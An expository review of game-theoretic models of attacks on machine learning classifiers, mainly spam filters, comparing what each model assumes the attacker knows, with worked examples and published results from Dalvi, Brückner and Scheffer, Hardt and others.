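# What game-theoretic models of attacks on machine learning assume the attacker knows

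## The players, their moves and what the attacker may know

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers all learn from examples, so anyone who can alter those examples, or the inputs that arrive later, can cause errors. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a simple spam filter while leaving the message readable. Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest as a game, a mathematical model in which each player's result depends on what both players do, and many researchers have since done the same.

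Every game-theoretic model of an attack on machine learning makes an assumption about what the attacker knows. Many of the model's predictions can depend on this assumption, but it is easy to miss because it is often implied by the order of moves or by a single word such as "black-box".

The learner (also called the "defender" or "classifier") is the player who trains and uses a model. The attacker, or adversary, alters inputs or training data so that the model makes mistakes.

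In evasion, the attacker changes an input at prediction time without altering the trained model. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap". In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data so that the learner produces a faulty model, for example by slipping doctored PDF files into the collection that trains a malware detector. An evader may be able to inspect the finished model, but a poisoner acts before it exists and has to predict how the altered data will affect it.

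### The choices that fix a game

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. They asked researchers to state the rules: the attacker's goal, what it knows, what changes it may make, who goes first and whether the game repeats. Game theorists would classify these as payoffs, information, moves and rounds.

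A payoff is the number a player tries to maximize. In *Playing to Learn Better*, Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020) define the attacker's payoff as the chance that the learner errs, times the value of that error to the attacker, minus the cost of altering the input. The learner's payoff is the chance of a correct answer, times the value of that answer, minus the cost of running the classifier. Other models are zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains exactly what the learner loses.

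In a single-round game, each player moves once. If neither sees the other's move, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy may be mixed, meaning the player sets a probability for each move and picks one at random. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other sees that move before replying. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) describes games for neural networks in which the classifier commits first, the attacker commits first, or neither sees the other's move. When the classifier commits first, the game is equivalent to adversarial training, a defence in which the learner trains on attacked inputs.

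Moving first is usually a disadvantage in these games. Gilmer and colleagues explain why this is so for an attacker. If the attacker's method for altering inputs ignores the learner's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the learner can sample and train against. The learner can't do this when the method depends on the model's parameters, because the distribution is then no longer fixed.

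*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) measures the effect of the order of moves. In its game, the defender deploys an image classifier with or without protection against altered images. The attacker prepares its images on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target it cannot see, and chooses whether that surrogate is protected. The target's error rates for one attack method on ImageNet, a large public image collection, were as follows.

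| | Target unprotected | Target protected |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate unprotected | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Surrogate protected | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If neither player sees the other's choice before choosing, the defender does best to leave its model unprotected 21.53% of the time, and the expected error rate is 36.07%. If the attacker sees the defender's choice before responding, the defender does best to always protect the model, and the error rate rises to 36.41%.

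That gap of 0.34 points is small, and it depends on a rule in their Stackelberg game that the defender must commit to one option, not to probabilities over the options. An attacker who knew the probabilities but not which option was drawn would get 36.07% with either surrogate, no more than in the blind game. "The attacker sees the learner's move" can therefore mean that the attacker sees the model, or only that it sees the probabilities from which the learner draws a model. Dasgupta and colleagues report that researchers usually assume the attacker knows the model's parameters. In their own game, where the learner picks among several classifiers, they take this to mean that the attacker knows the probabilities.

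An iterated game has many moves. The attacker can submit a query, which is an input sent to see the model's output, and then adapt to that output. The learner may also retrain. In Biggio and colleagues' example, the filter's owner retrains on the new spam, "che4p" becomes a sign of spam, and the spammer has to look for another spelling.

In a Bayesian game, a player is unsure of something, such as the other player's costs, and holds a probability distribution over it. This uncertainty is usually modelled by giving the opponent one of several "types", an approach that goes back to a 1967 paper by John Harsanyi. In the game described by Dasgupta and colleagues, the attacker's type is how strongly it alters its inputs. The learner knows the list of types, estimates how likely each is and maximises its average payoff over them. Only the learner is uncertain in this game, and the attacker still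 knows the learner's strategy. Calling a game "Bayesian" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker lacks any information.

Many of these solutions also assume common knowledge, meaning that both players know the game's payoffs and options, know that the other knows them, and so on. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), which covers security games in general, acknowledges that this assumption may not hold.

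### Two filters and a spammer

An example shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing which filter is in use. A spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message and blocks the message if the total is above 0. The spammer's message scores 3. The spammer can only add words. Each added word lowers the spammer's payoff by 1, and delivery raises it by 3. The learner runs one of two filters. Filter A assigns a weight of −2 to each of "meeting" and "agenda", and filter B assigns a weight of −2 to each of "thesis" and "regards". No other added word lowers the score.

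Suppose the spammer knows that the filter is A. Adding "meeting" alone lowers the score to 1, which is still above 0, so the filter blocks the message and the spammer loses 1. Adding "agenda" as well lowers the score to −1, so the message gets through and the spammer's payoff is 3 − 2 = 1. A third word would only reduce the payoff. If the spammer knows that the filter is B, adding "thesis" and "regards" gives the same payoff.

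This is a single-round Stackelberg game with the learner as leader. The spammer gains by seeing which filter the learner chose, because the words that get a message past filter A don't work against filter B. The trick is old, and Biggio and Roli describe spammers who use a reference vocabulary to guess which words are typical of legitimate mail, then pad their messages with these "good words".

### The parts of the attacker's knowledge

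Biggio and Roli split what an attacker may know into four components and write them together as θ = (D, X, f, w). With the spam filter as illustration, they are:

- the training data, D: the sorted mail from which the learner worked out the weights;
- the feature set, X: the fact that the filter looks at words and ignores, say, the time of sending;
- the learning algorithm, f, together with the objective it minimises in training: the fact that the filter adds up weights, and the way training penalises its mistakes;
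- the trained parameters, w: the −2 on "meeting" and the −2 on "agenda".

These kinds of knowledge overlap. A spammer who has the training mail, the feature set and the algorithm can train a copy of the filter and read its weights, which will match the original's apart from differences caused by randomness in training. A spammer who already has the weights doesn't need the training mail to evade the filter.

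Three further things matter at least as much, and a list like this can hide them.

The attacker may know the data distribution, the population from which the training examples came. In the usual partial-knowledge setting of Biggio and Roli, the attacker has neither the training data nor the parameters, but it can gather a substitute data set, ideally from the same distribution, and train a surrogate model on it. Fenaux and colleagues describe attackers who do not interact with the target until they deliver the attack, and add that these attackers typically train their surrogates on the same data set as the target. Assuming that the attacker can get such data is modest for a classifier built on public images but strong for a filter built on one company's private mail, and a description such as "no access to the model" leaves this assumption out.

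The four components don't include the learner's losses from each kind of error. An attacker who sees the finished model can ignore these losses, but one who moves first, or without seeing the model, has to predict what the learner will do, which depends on them. For example, a university might run filter B because losing a student's email about a thesis hurts it more than letting in some spam. A spammer who knew this could guess the filter without seeing it. In a zero-sum game, an attacker who knows its own payoff also knows the learner's, so the model assumes this knowledge without stating it.

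Sources differ on whether the right to query the model counts as part of the attacker's knowledge. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues included a fifth component, feedback from the deployed classifier, such as the labels it gives to some samples. The later list of four leaves it out, and Biggio and Roli mention feedback only when they describe particular scenarios. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count query access as a capability, alongside control over training data, and treat knowledge separately. Their taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes access most explicit, by defining a security game with a set of switches that includes one for seeing the trained model and another for using it as a black box.

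Not every paper states whether the attacker may query the model, and that omission matters more than how a paper classifies the right to query. Two attackers who start with the same knowledge can end up knowing very different amounts if only one of them may send test messages to an account behind the filter. The form of the answer also matters, and Vassilev and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, in which the model returns its confidence, from decision-based attacks, in which it returns only a label. Gilmer and colleagues add that a model may cap the number of queries.

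It is also hard to infer what the attacker knew from the attack itself. *SHERLOC* (2026) describes an attacker by its knowledge, capability and objective, and shows that different combinations of the three can produce identical attacks. For example, a message containing "meeting" and "agenda" might come from a spammer who has read filter A's weights or from one who guessed which words to include.

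### White, grey and black boxes

Most papers summarise the attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or grey-box. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the natural reference for current usage. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (the settings that the learner fixes before training). The definition also covers adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, though it may have query access. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. Another common grey-box attacker knows the feature representation and has data distributed identically to the training data.

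Biggio and Roli use the same colour labels but define them slightly differently. Their white-box attacker knows all of θ. Their typical grey-box attacker knows X and the kind of algorithm, and estimates the rest from substitute data. Their black-box attacker, which they also call "zero-knowledge", has to estimate everything, but they point out that it still has partial knowledge. It knows what task the model performs, and so roughly what kind of data trained it. It also needs some idea of the features. For example, adding code that never executes has no effect on a malware detector that watches programs run, so an attacker who did not know that the detector works this way would fail to evade it.

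Papers draw the line between white-box and grey-box attacks differently. Under the NIST definition, an attacker with the parameters but not the training data is grey-box, yet the same document's description of white-box evasion requires only the architecture and parameters. Fenaux and colleagues define white-box attacks by their use of the parameters. In their 2014 evasion experiments, Biggio and colleagues credited the attacker with "perfect knowledge" while assuming that it did not have the training set. An evasion attacker can do without the training data because the parameters are enough, but a poisoning attacker has to work out how the learner's data and its own will combine in training, and the parameters of an earlier model are a poor substitute for the learner's data.

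Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers study white-box attackers mainly to test systems against the worst case, and they call black-box attacks the most practical. Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, whose owners guard the parameters, and think that limits on queries can mostly stop black-box attacks. They therefore consider transfer attacks, which are computed on a surrogate but also succeed against the target, the most realistic threat. These judgments rest on the access an outsider would plausibly have, not on counts of actual attacks.

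Fenaux and colleagues also use the attacker's access to determine the order of moves. White-box and black-box attackers can react to the deployed model, so both play a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader. A transfer attacker cannot react, so its game is simultaneous. This treats a whole series of queries as a single move. If each query counts as a move, a black-box attack is an iterated game, which is how it is listed in the table.

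| Game | What the attacker knows when it moves | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, both move blind (Nash equilibrium) | Both players' options and payoffs, if these are common knowledge, but not the model that the learner chose | Transfer attack |
| Stackelberg, learner leads | The learner's move: the trained model, or the probabilities from which the learner draws one | White-box evasion |
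| Stackelberg, attacker leads | Nothing of the final model; it must foresee the learner's reply from the algorithm, the data and the learner's costs | Poisoning before training |
| Bayesian | Its own type, and a probability distribution over whatever it cannot see; possibly everything, if only the learner is unsure | Any colour of box |
| Iterated, model stays fixed | Little at first, then more with each answer | Black-box evasion by query |
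| Iterated, learner retrains | Past answers, which may describe a model no longer in use | Spammers against a filter that learns from new spam |

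## Single-round games in which the attacker sees the classifier

An attacker who sees the finished classifier can work out the easiest way to evade it before sending anything. The attacker had this advantage in the first game in the field. Several later games kept it but changed the attacker's goal or what the learner knows about the attacker, and a few reversed the order of moves.

### A spammer who knows every weight

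Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, set a learner who filters email against a spammer who rewrites it. The learner labels each message x as spam (+) or legitimate (−). The spammer may turn a spam message x into another message, A(x), but can't touch legitimate mail. Each player maximises an average over all messages x with true class y:

Learner: Σ P(x, y) · [u(C(A(x)), y) − measuring costs]

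Spammer: Σ P(x, y) · [v(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here C(A(x)) is the label the filter gives to the message in the form the spammer sends it. The learner values that label at u and the spammer values it at v. Measuring some features may also reduce the learner's payoff, and W is the amount by which changing the message reduces the spammer's. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss. In the tests, a spam message that got through added 20 to the spammer's payoff and took 1 from the learner's, while blocking a legitimate message took 10, 100 or 1,000 from the learner's payoff and added nothing to the spammer's.

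Dalvi and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium exists in a special case, where turning one message into another either lowers the spammer's payoff by one unit or is impossible. Finding it requires both players to know the probability of every possible message. In general, the number of strategies grows so fast with the number of features that Dalvi and colleagues modeled a sequence of moves instead of computing an equilibrium. The learner trains a filter as if nobody will attack it, the spammer computes the best disguise against that filter, and the learner computes the best reply to the disguise.

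The filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words within each class as independent of one another. Its log-odds that a message is spam are therefore a sum with one term per feature:

LO(x) = log [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | +) / P(xᵢ | −)]

The filter blocks the message when LO(x) is above a threshold, which depends on the learner's costs:

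threshold = log [(u(−, −) − u(+, −)) / (u(+, +) − u(−, +))]

Suppose that each correct decision is worth 1 to the learner, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 11/2, so the filter blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. If a blocked legitimate message is worth −1,000, the ratio is 500.5. The spammer has to close the gap between LO(x) and the threshold. A spammer who knew every word's weight but not the values the learner assigns to these outcomes wouldn't know how large that gap was.

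Changing feature i to a new value costs the spammer Wᵢ and lowers the log-odds by ΔLOᵢ. Finding the cheapest disguise is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Let δ be 1 for each change that the spammer makes and 0 for each that it doesn't:

minimise Σ Wᵢ δᵢ, subject to Σ ΔLOᵢ δᵢ ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value per feature

The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Rounding the log-odds to whole numbers makes it manageable, because a program can then build up the answer one feature at a time. The spammer uses the disguise if it costs less than delivery is worth, and otherwise sends the original. If the only possible change is to add words at a fixed cost each, the spammer adds the most innocent-looking words first.

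The learner's best reply changes one quantity in the naive Bayes formula. The attack leaves legitimate mail and the overall share of spam as they were, and affects only the probability that a spam message looks like x′:

P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), summed over every message x that the spammer would send as x′

In the earlier example of filter A, adding "meeting" and "agenda" was the easiest way to get spam past the filter. A learner that responds this way treats messages that contain both words and fall just below the threshold as more likely to be spam, because it adds up the probabilities of all the spam that would end up looking like them.

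The formula also makes the new filter accept blatant spam that the spammer could profitably have disguised. A well-informed spammer would never send such a message undisguised, so the sum is empty and P_A is zero. Dalvi and colleagues note the benefit that some legitimate messages naive Bayes used to block by mistake now arrive. But blatant spam from someone who didn't know how to disguise it would arrive as well.

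The analysis rests on five assumptions:

1. Both players have complete information. They know each other's costs and payoffs, and the naive Bayes model with all its probabilities.
2. The spammer believes that the learner is unaware of it, and so expects to face the plain naive Bayes filter.
3. The learner assumes that the spammer uses the optimal disguise.
4. Nobody has tampered with the training set.
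5. The costs of changes behave like distances: they are never negative, they are zero only when nothing changes, and a detour never costs less than the direct route.

Dalvi and colleagues admit that full knowledge of the other side's parameters is "unlikely to be the case in practice", though they think each player could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek call perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and instead let their attacker query it.

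The spammer knows everything about the learner's current filter but doesn't realize that the learner is about to replace it. This mistaken belief matters as much as the spammer's knowledge. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, describe these assumptions as a simplification of the real contest.

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the 481 each filter missed when the learner's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10.

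| What the spammer could do | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters' worth of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words defeated naive Bayes completely. The new filter missed 93 messages in total. The spammer doesn't alter the 94 messages that would pass anyway, so the filter probably caught nearly every disguised one. It also blocked no legitimate mail in either of the word-adding tests, where naive Bayes blocked two messages. Synonyms were harder, but the new filter still caught about two thirds of the spam.

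These figures show what a learner can achieve when it predicts the disguise exactly and the spammer doesn't anticipate the learner's response. Dalvi and colleagues didn't report how well the adversary-aware filter handles unaltered spam, but the formula implies that it would do badly. The spammer reacts to the new filter only in a repeated version of the game.

### A learner who anticipates the reply

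*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) removes the learner's second move. The learner commits to a classifier, the attacker sees it and alters the data, and the game ends. The learner therefore has to choose the classifier that will do best after the attacker reacts. The attacker, which the paper calls the data generator, represents all email senders together, including honest ones.

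The classifier gives a message with features x the score w·x, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and a positive score means spam. Write zᵢ for the altered version of message xᵢ. The game is then a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

the learner chooses w to minimise Σ cᵢ ℓ(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where z₁, …, zₙ minimise Σ aᵢ g(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2n) Σ ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²

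The functions ℓ and g are the losses of the learner and the attacker, and cᵢ and aᵢ measure how much each message matters to them. The term with λ penalizes large weights, and ρ sets the penalty for changing a message from its original form. Problems of this kind are hard to solve in general, but Brückner and Scheffer made theirs tractable by deriving the form the attacker's reply must take.

The classifier responds to a message only through its score. If the attacker moves a message at right angles to w, the score stays the same but the attacker still pays for the distance, so a rational attacker moves only along w. The algebra confirms this. At the attacker's optimum, the derivative of its cost with respect to zᵢ is zero:

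aᵢ g′(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) w + (ρ/n)(zᵢ − xᵢ) = 0

Rearranging gives

zᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −(n aᵢ/ρ) g′(w·zᵢ, yᵢ)

A single number, τᵢ, therefore describes the attacker's reply to each message, and the message's score changes from w·xᵢ to w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖². Substituting this score into the learner's problem removes the inner optimisation and leaves one problem in w and the τᵢ. Standard software can find a local solution if the losses are smooth enough.

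The simplest case is a linear loss, g = w·z, where the attacker wants every score to be as low as possible. The derivative g′ is then 1. If all messages matter equally, so that each aᵢ is 1/n, the attacker moves every message by −w/ρ, which lowers its score by ‖w‖²/ρ. For example, suppose "cheap" has a weight of 1, "meeting" has a weight of −2, and ρ is 2. The attacker lowers the "cheap" feature by 0.5 and raises the "meeting" feature by 1. The score falls by 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which equals ‖w‖²/ρ = (1² + (−2)²)/2.

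The learner can allow for this fall in advance. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by a wide margin, is normally trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1. Against the attacker in the example, the learner should aim for at least 3.5 and at most 1.5 on the original messages, which become 1 and −1 after the attack. Brückner and Scheffer show that the game with linear loss is equivalent to an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins. The learner also has an extra reason to keep the weights small, because the fall in the score grows with their square.

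The derivation requires that the attacker can reach every point in the feature space. A real spammer can't, because an email either contains a word such as "meeting" or doesn't. Brückner and Scheffer encoded emails this way in their tests, so the attacker's reply in the model only approximates what a spammer could do.

The attacker in this game, like any evader who sees the finished model, needs to know only the weights and its own costs. The learner has to know what the attacker wants and its costs for changing the data. Brückner and Scheffer did not have this information about real spammers, so they treated all messages as equally important and tuned the cost parameters by cross-validation, testing values on held-back parts of the training data.

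### The test on four email collections

Brückner and Scheffer tested their classifiers on four collections of email, each sorted by date. The collections contained 169,612 messages from an email provider (2007–2010), 128,117 from mailing lists with added spam (1999–2006), 108,178 private messages (2005–2010) and 75,496 from TREC 2007, a public spam collection covering about three months. They drew training samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 emails in each collection and tested on the later ones, split into 20 parts.

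They scored each method by its F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. They counted a win whenever one method did significantly better than another on one of the 80 parts. The table gives wins and losses for three versions of the Stackelberg game. In the logistic version, the attacker gains little from lowering a score that is already well below zero. In the worst-case version, the attacker aims only to increase the learner's loss.

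| Opponent | Logistic version | Linear version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69–6 | 54–6 | 50–8 |
| Logistic regression | 57–5 | 48–6 | 29–0 |
| SVM for invariances | 30–18 | 23–20 | 10–39 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16–14 | 17–33 | 2–57 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case | 48–9 | 46–17 | |
| Stackelberg, linear | 23–10 | | 17–46 |
| Stackelberg, logistic | | 10–23 | 9–48 |

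All three versions beat the two methods that ignore the attacker, and the logistic version won more comparisons than it lost against every other method. The advantage was small on TREC 2007, where most methods performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer think three months is so short that the later spam looked almost the same as the earlier spam, so there was no change for a model of the attacker to predict. On the email provider's messages, the advantage over ordinary methods also shrank as the training set grew.

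The logistic version sensibly predicted who would change their messages, even though it penalized changes by honest senders and spammers equally. At the lowest penalty tested, its data generator on average added 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 words to each legitimate message and deleted 1.6. Honest senders mostly have no reason to change their messages, because the filter already delivers them.

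The results are weaker evidence about what spammers know. The emails already existed when Brückner and Scheffer trained their filters, so no spammer could have seen those filters or aimed at them. The tests measured how well each model predicted changes in spam over the years, whatever the cause. The near-tie of 16 to 14 is another reason for caution, because Nash logistic regression assumes that the attacker does *not* see the learner's model, and it still produced a filter that worked about as well.

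### Applicants who know the rule

Someone who reacts to a classifier is not always an attacker in the usual sense. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well, and uses the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books to help their child get in.

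In their game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier f, and a player called Contestant may then change its features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). The classifier outputs 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Jury wants the output to match the true class of the original x, while Contestant chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance raises f(y) from −1 to 1, so Contestant will change its features only if doing so gets it accepted at a cost below 2.

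In the full-information version, both players know the cost function, the population and the true classification rule. Hardt and colleagues then consider a version in which Jury knows only the cost function and can ask for labelled examples. Contestant now knows only the cost function and the published classifier, but these are all it needs to choose its best reply in either version.

Knowing what books cost can be enough for the school to make a public rule work. Suppose a book costs 0.02 and the school wants to admit children from homes that originally had at least 200 books. A family will buy up to 99 books, because 100 would cost 2. The school should therefore ask for 299. A family with 200 books buys 99 more for 1.98 and gets in, while a family with 199 would have to buy 100, so it buys none. The school makes the same decisions as it would if nobody could buy books, although the families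 it admits may have to pay for extra books.

Hardt and colleagues prove a more general result for "separable" costs, which have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. The book example fits this form because the cost is the value of the new collection minus the value of the old one. For such costs, they give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses their definition of the game, but studies local optima because finding the global one is computationally intractable.

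They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of the revenue that spammers would lose by changing each feature. Removing a link to malware, for example, would cost them a lot because it defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier did better than an ordinary SVM even when the estimated costs were wrong and only a little gaming took place. Tolerance for wrong estimates matters because a real learner would have to estimate these costs too.

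Hardt and colleagues distinguish strategic classification from earlier work on spam. They describe that work as zero-sum and so unsuited to cases where both sides gain, as when a good college admits a good student. They cite Dalvi and colleagues as an example, but the payoffs in that paper's tests aren't zero-sum. Brückner and Scheffer's game is closer to strategic classification, since the learner moves first in both. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) groups these two games as one-shot games and notes that the right notion of equilibrium depends on the order in which the players reveal information.

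### Attackers who want only to do harm

A minimax model leaves out the attacker's goals and costs. The learner specifies which changes an attacker could make and chooses the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss under those changes. This is a zero-sum game in which the learner moves first.

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) models an attacker who can delete up to K features from each input. The classifier, a kind of SVM, minimises the loss after the worst such deletion, so it doesn't put too much weight on any one feature. For example, a filter might block messages that score above 0, and a spam message might score 3. If the whole score comes from the word "pills", deleting that word lowers the score to 0 and the message gets through. If three words contribute 1 each, deleting one leaves a score of 2 and the filter still blocks the message.

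Other minimax models differ mainly in the changes they allow. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) describes two of them. In one, each input can lie anywhere in a box around its recorded value. In the other, the learner knows only the mean and spread of each class and prepares for the worst distribution that fits them.

In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) compare a loose limit on the attacker with a tighter one. Their "free-range" attacker can move each feature of a malicious input by up to a fraction C of the distance to the feature's lowest or highest possible value. Their "restrained" attacker moves inputs towards a target that looks innocent, such as the average legitimate input, and can cover a smaller share of the distance when the target is further away. The tighter limit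 reflects that spam is no longer useful to the spammer if it changes too much.

They say that they make no specific assumptions about what the attacker knows of the learning system, and that a free-range attacker needs to know only the valid range of each feature. This is true of the attacks they permit, but the learner prepares for the permitted change that does the most damage given its weights, and only an attacker that knew the weights could be sure of finding that change. A minimax model therefore covers the fully informed attacker without an explicit assumption about what the attacker knows.

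Zhou and colleagues tested the two models by moving malicious inputs towards randomly chosen innocent ones, an attack they designed to match neither model. Classifiers built for severe attacks were too pessimistic when the attacks were much weaker. The classifier built for the restrained attacker was more robust over a wide range of attacks.

### Games in which the attacker leads

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues reverse the order of moves. Their attacker first chooses a transformation T and applies it to all its inputs. The learner observes T and chooses the classifier h_T that minimises its misclassification costs. The attacker foresees this reply and picks the T that brings it the most profit from inputs that get past h_T.

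One example is malware that sends spam from hijacked computers. A detector flags any computer that sends more than a certain number of emails. The malware's author can send fewer emails to avoid detection, but loses money on each one not sent. The learner can lower the threshold in response, but if it goes too low, the detector will flag too many innocent computers. The players reach an equilibrium when neither gains from a further change.

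Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues say that both players have "perfect information", meaning that each knows the other's payoffs and the learner sees the attacker's move. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, add that the attacker knows which algorithm and features the learner uses. Because the attacker moves first, it has to work out the final classifier from the learner's payoffs.

The model's main use is to predict which features will remain useful after attackers adapt. Kantarcioglu and Xi give an example with three features, each normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes. The two classes are equally common, and the attacker can multiply a feature by any constant. The attacker gains 1 for an undetected input, minus a penalty for each unit by which it changed the feature. The error rates without an attack follow from the distributions.

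| Feature | Mean, legitimate | Mean, malicious | Penalty per unit | Error rate without attack | Error rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| X₂ | 1 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| X₃ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

X₃ separates the classes best at first but is the worst choice in the long run, because the attacker can change it without penalty. X₁ remains useful because changing it carries a high penalty. X₂ gives the lowest error rate at equilibrium, which could not be predicted from its initial performance or its penalty alone.

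Liu and Chawla also used this order of moves in a 2009 workshop paper, but Brückner and Scheffer object to it. They argue that having the attacker reveal how future data will differ before the learner chooses a model contradicts the idea of an adversarial problem and makes the learner's task easy. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues answer that the learner has already deployed a classifier before the game begins. The attacker responds to that classifier, and the learner then adjusts its parameters to what it sees in the data. The game covers only these last two steps. This is a fair description of a learner who retrains quickly, but it leaves out the damage the attacker does before the retraining.

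The order of moves can change the result even when the players' interests are directly opposed. Return to filters A and B, and suppose that the spammer can add at most two words and cares only about delivery. If the learner chooses first, the spammer picks the two words that defeat the chosen filter and always gets through. If the spammer has to choose first, the learner picks the other filter and blocks everything. In general, for a learner's loss L,

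max over T of min over h of L(T, h) ≤ min over h of max over T of L(T, h)

The left side is the learner's loss when the attacker leads, and the right side is its loss when the learner leads. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues say that the zero-sum case of their game corresponds to the minimax models, but this is true only when the two sides are equal. Otherwise their game, in which the attacker leads, gives a lower estimate of the learner's loss than the minimax models do.

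### Does it matter that real filters are secret?

Brückner and Scheffer themselves raised an obvious objection to assuming a fully informed attacker. In their 2012 paper with Kanzow, they write that a Stackelberg game suits an attacker with full information about the model, but that this is usually "a pessimistic approximation of reality". Email providers and credit card companies don't publish complete descriptions of their security measures. The paper instead develops Nash prediction games, in which neither player sees the other's move.

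Their earlier paper gave a reason not to rely on this secrecy: spammers can experiment with a filter and learn from the results. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point, adding that information about a classifier may leak and that regulation sometimes requires transparency. These arguments make it plausible that attackers learn something about the classifier, but they don't show that attackers learn everything.

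A mathematical argument also supports assuming full knowledge, whatever attackers actually know. Suppose that the game is zero-sum and that the learner chooses the classifier w* with the smallest worst-case loss, V. No permitted change can make the loss of w* greater than V, so a less informed attacker may choose a less damaging change but can't push the loss above V. This limit holds as long as the model includes every change that the attacker can make. A learner that overestimates the attacker's knowledge may give up some accuracy.

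This argument doesn't apply to games in which the attacker has goals of its own, where assuming that the attacker knows everything isn't necessarily the cautious choice. The learner prepares for what an informed attacker would want to do, and an uninformed one may do something worse for the learner. If the school in the book example kept its threshold of 299 secret, a family with 200 books wouldn't know to buy 99 more, and the school would reject a child it wanted to admit. Similarly, the filter of Dalvi and colleagues would let blatant spam through, because it is designed for spammers who know enough not to send it.

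A learner can get the guarantee back by using a minimax model, but Kantarcioglu and Xi call minimax solutions too pessimistic because they ignore the attacker's goals. Brückner and Scheffer's results are consistent with this criticism. Their worst-case and logistic versions both let the attacker see the classifier, but make different assumptions about its goals. The logistic version did better in 48 of the 57 comparisons that showed a significant difference. On real email, then, assuming that spammers want only to harm the learner hurt performance more than assuming that they can see the filter.

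## Single-round games with hidden information

Suppose that the spammer in the earlier example can't see whether the learner runs filter A or filter B, and thinks the two are equally likely. Filter A still lets the message through only if the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda", and filter B only if the spammer adds "thesis" and "regards". Each added word lowers the spammer's payoff by 1. The spammer can give up, add one pair for an even chance of delivery, or add all four words and be sure of delivery.

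| Spammer's choice | Chance of delivery | Payoff if delivery is worth 3 | Payoff if delivery is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one pair | 1/2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add both pairs | 1 | −1 | 1 |

When delivery is worth 3, the spammer gives up, although it would have made 1 if it had known the filter. When delivery is worth 5, it disguises its message by adding all four words and makes 1 instead of 3. Secrecy therefore helps the learner only when delivery is worth less than 4. Above that value, every message still arrives, and secrecy only reduces the spammer's profit.

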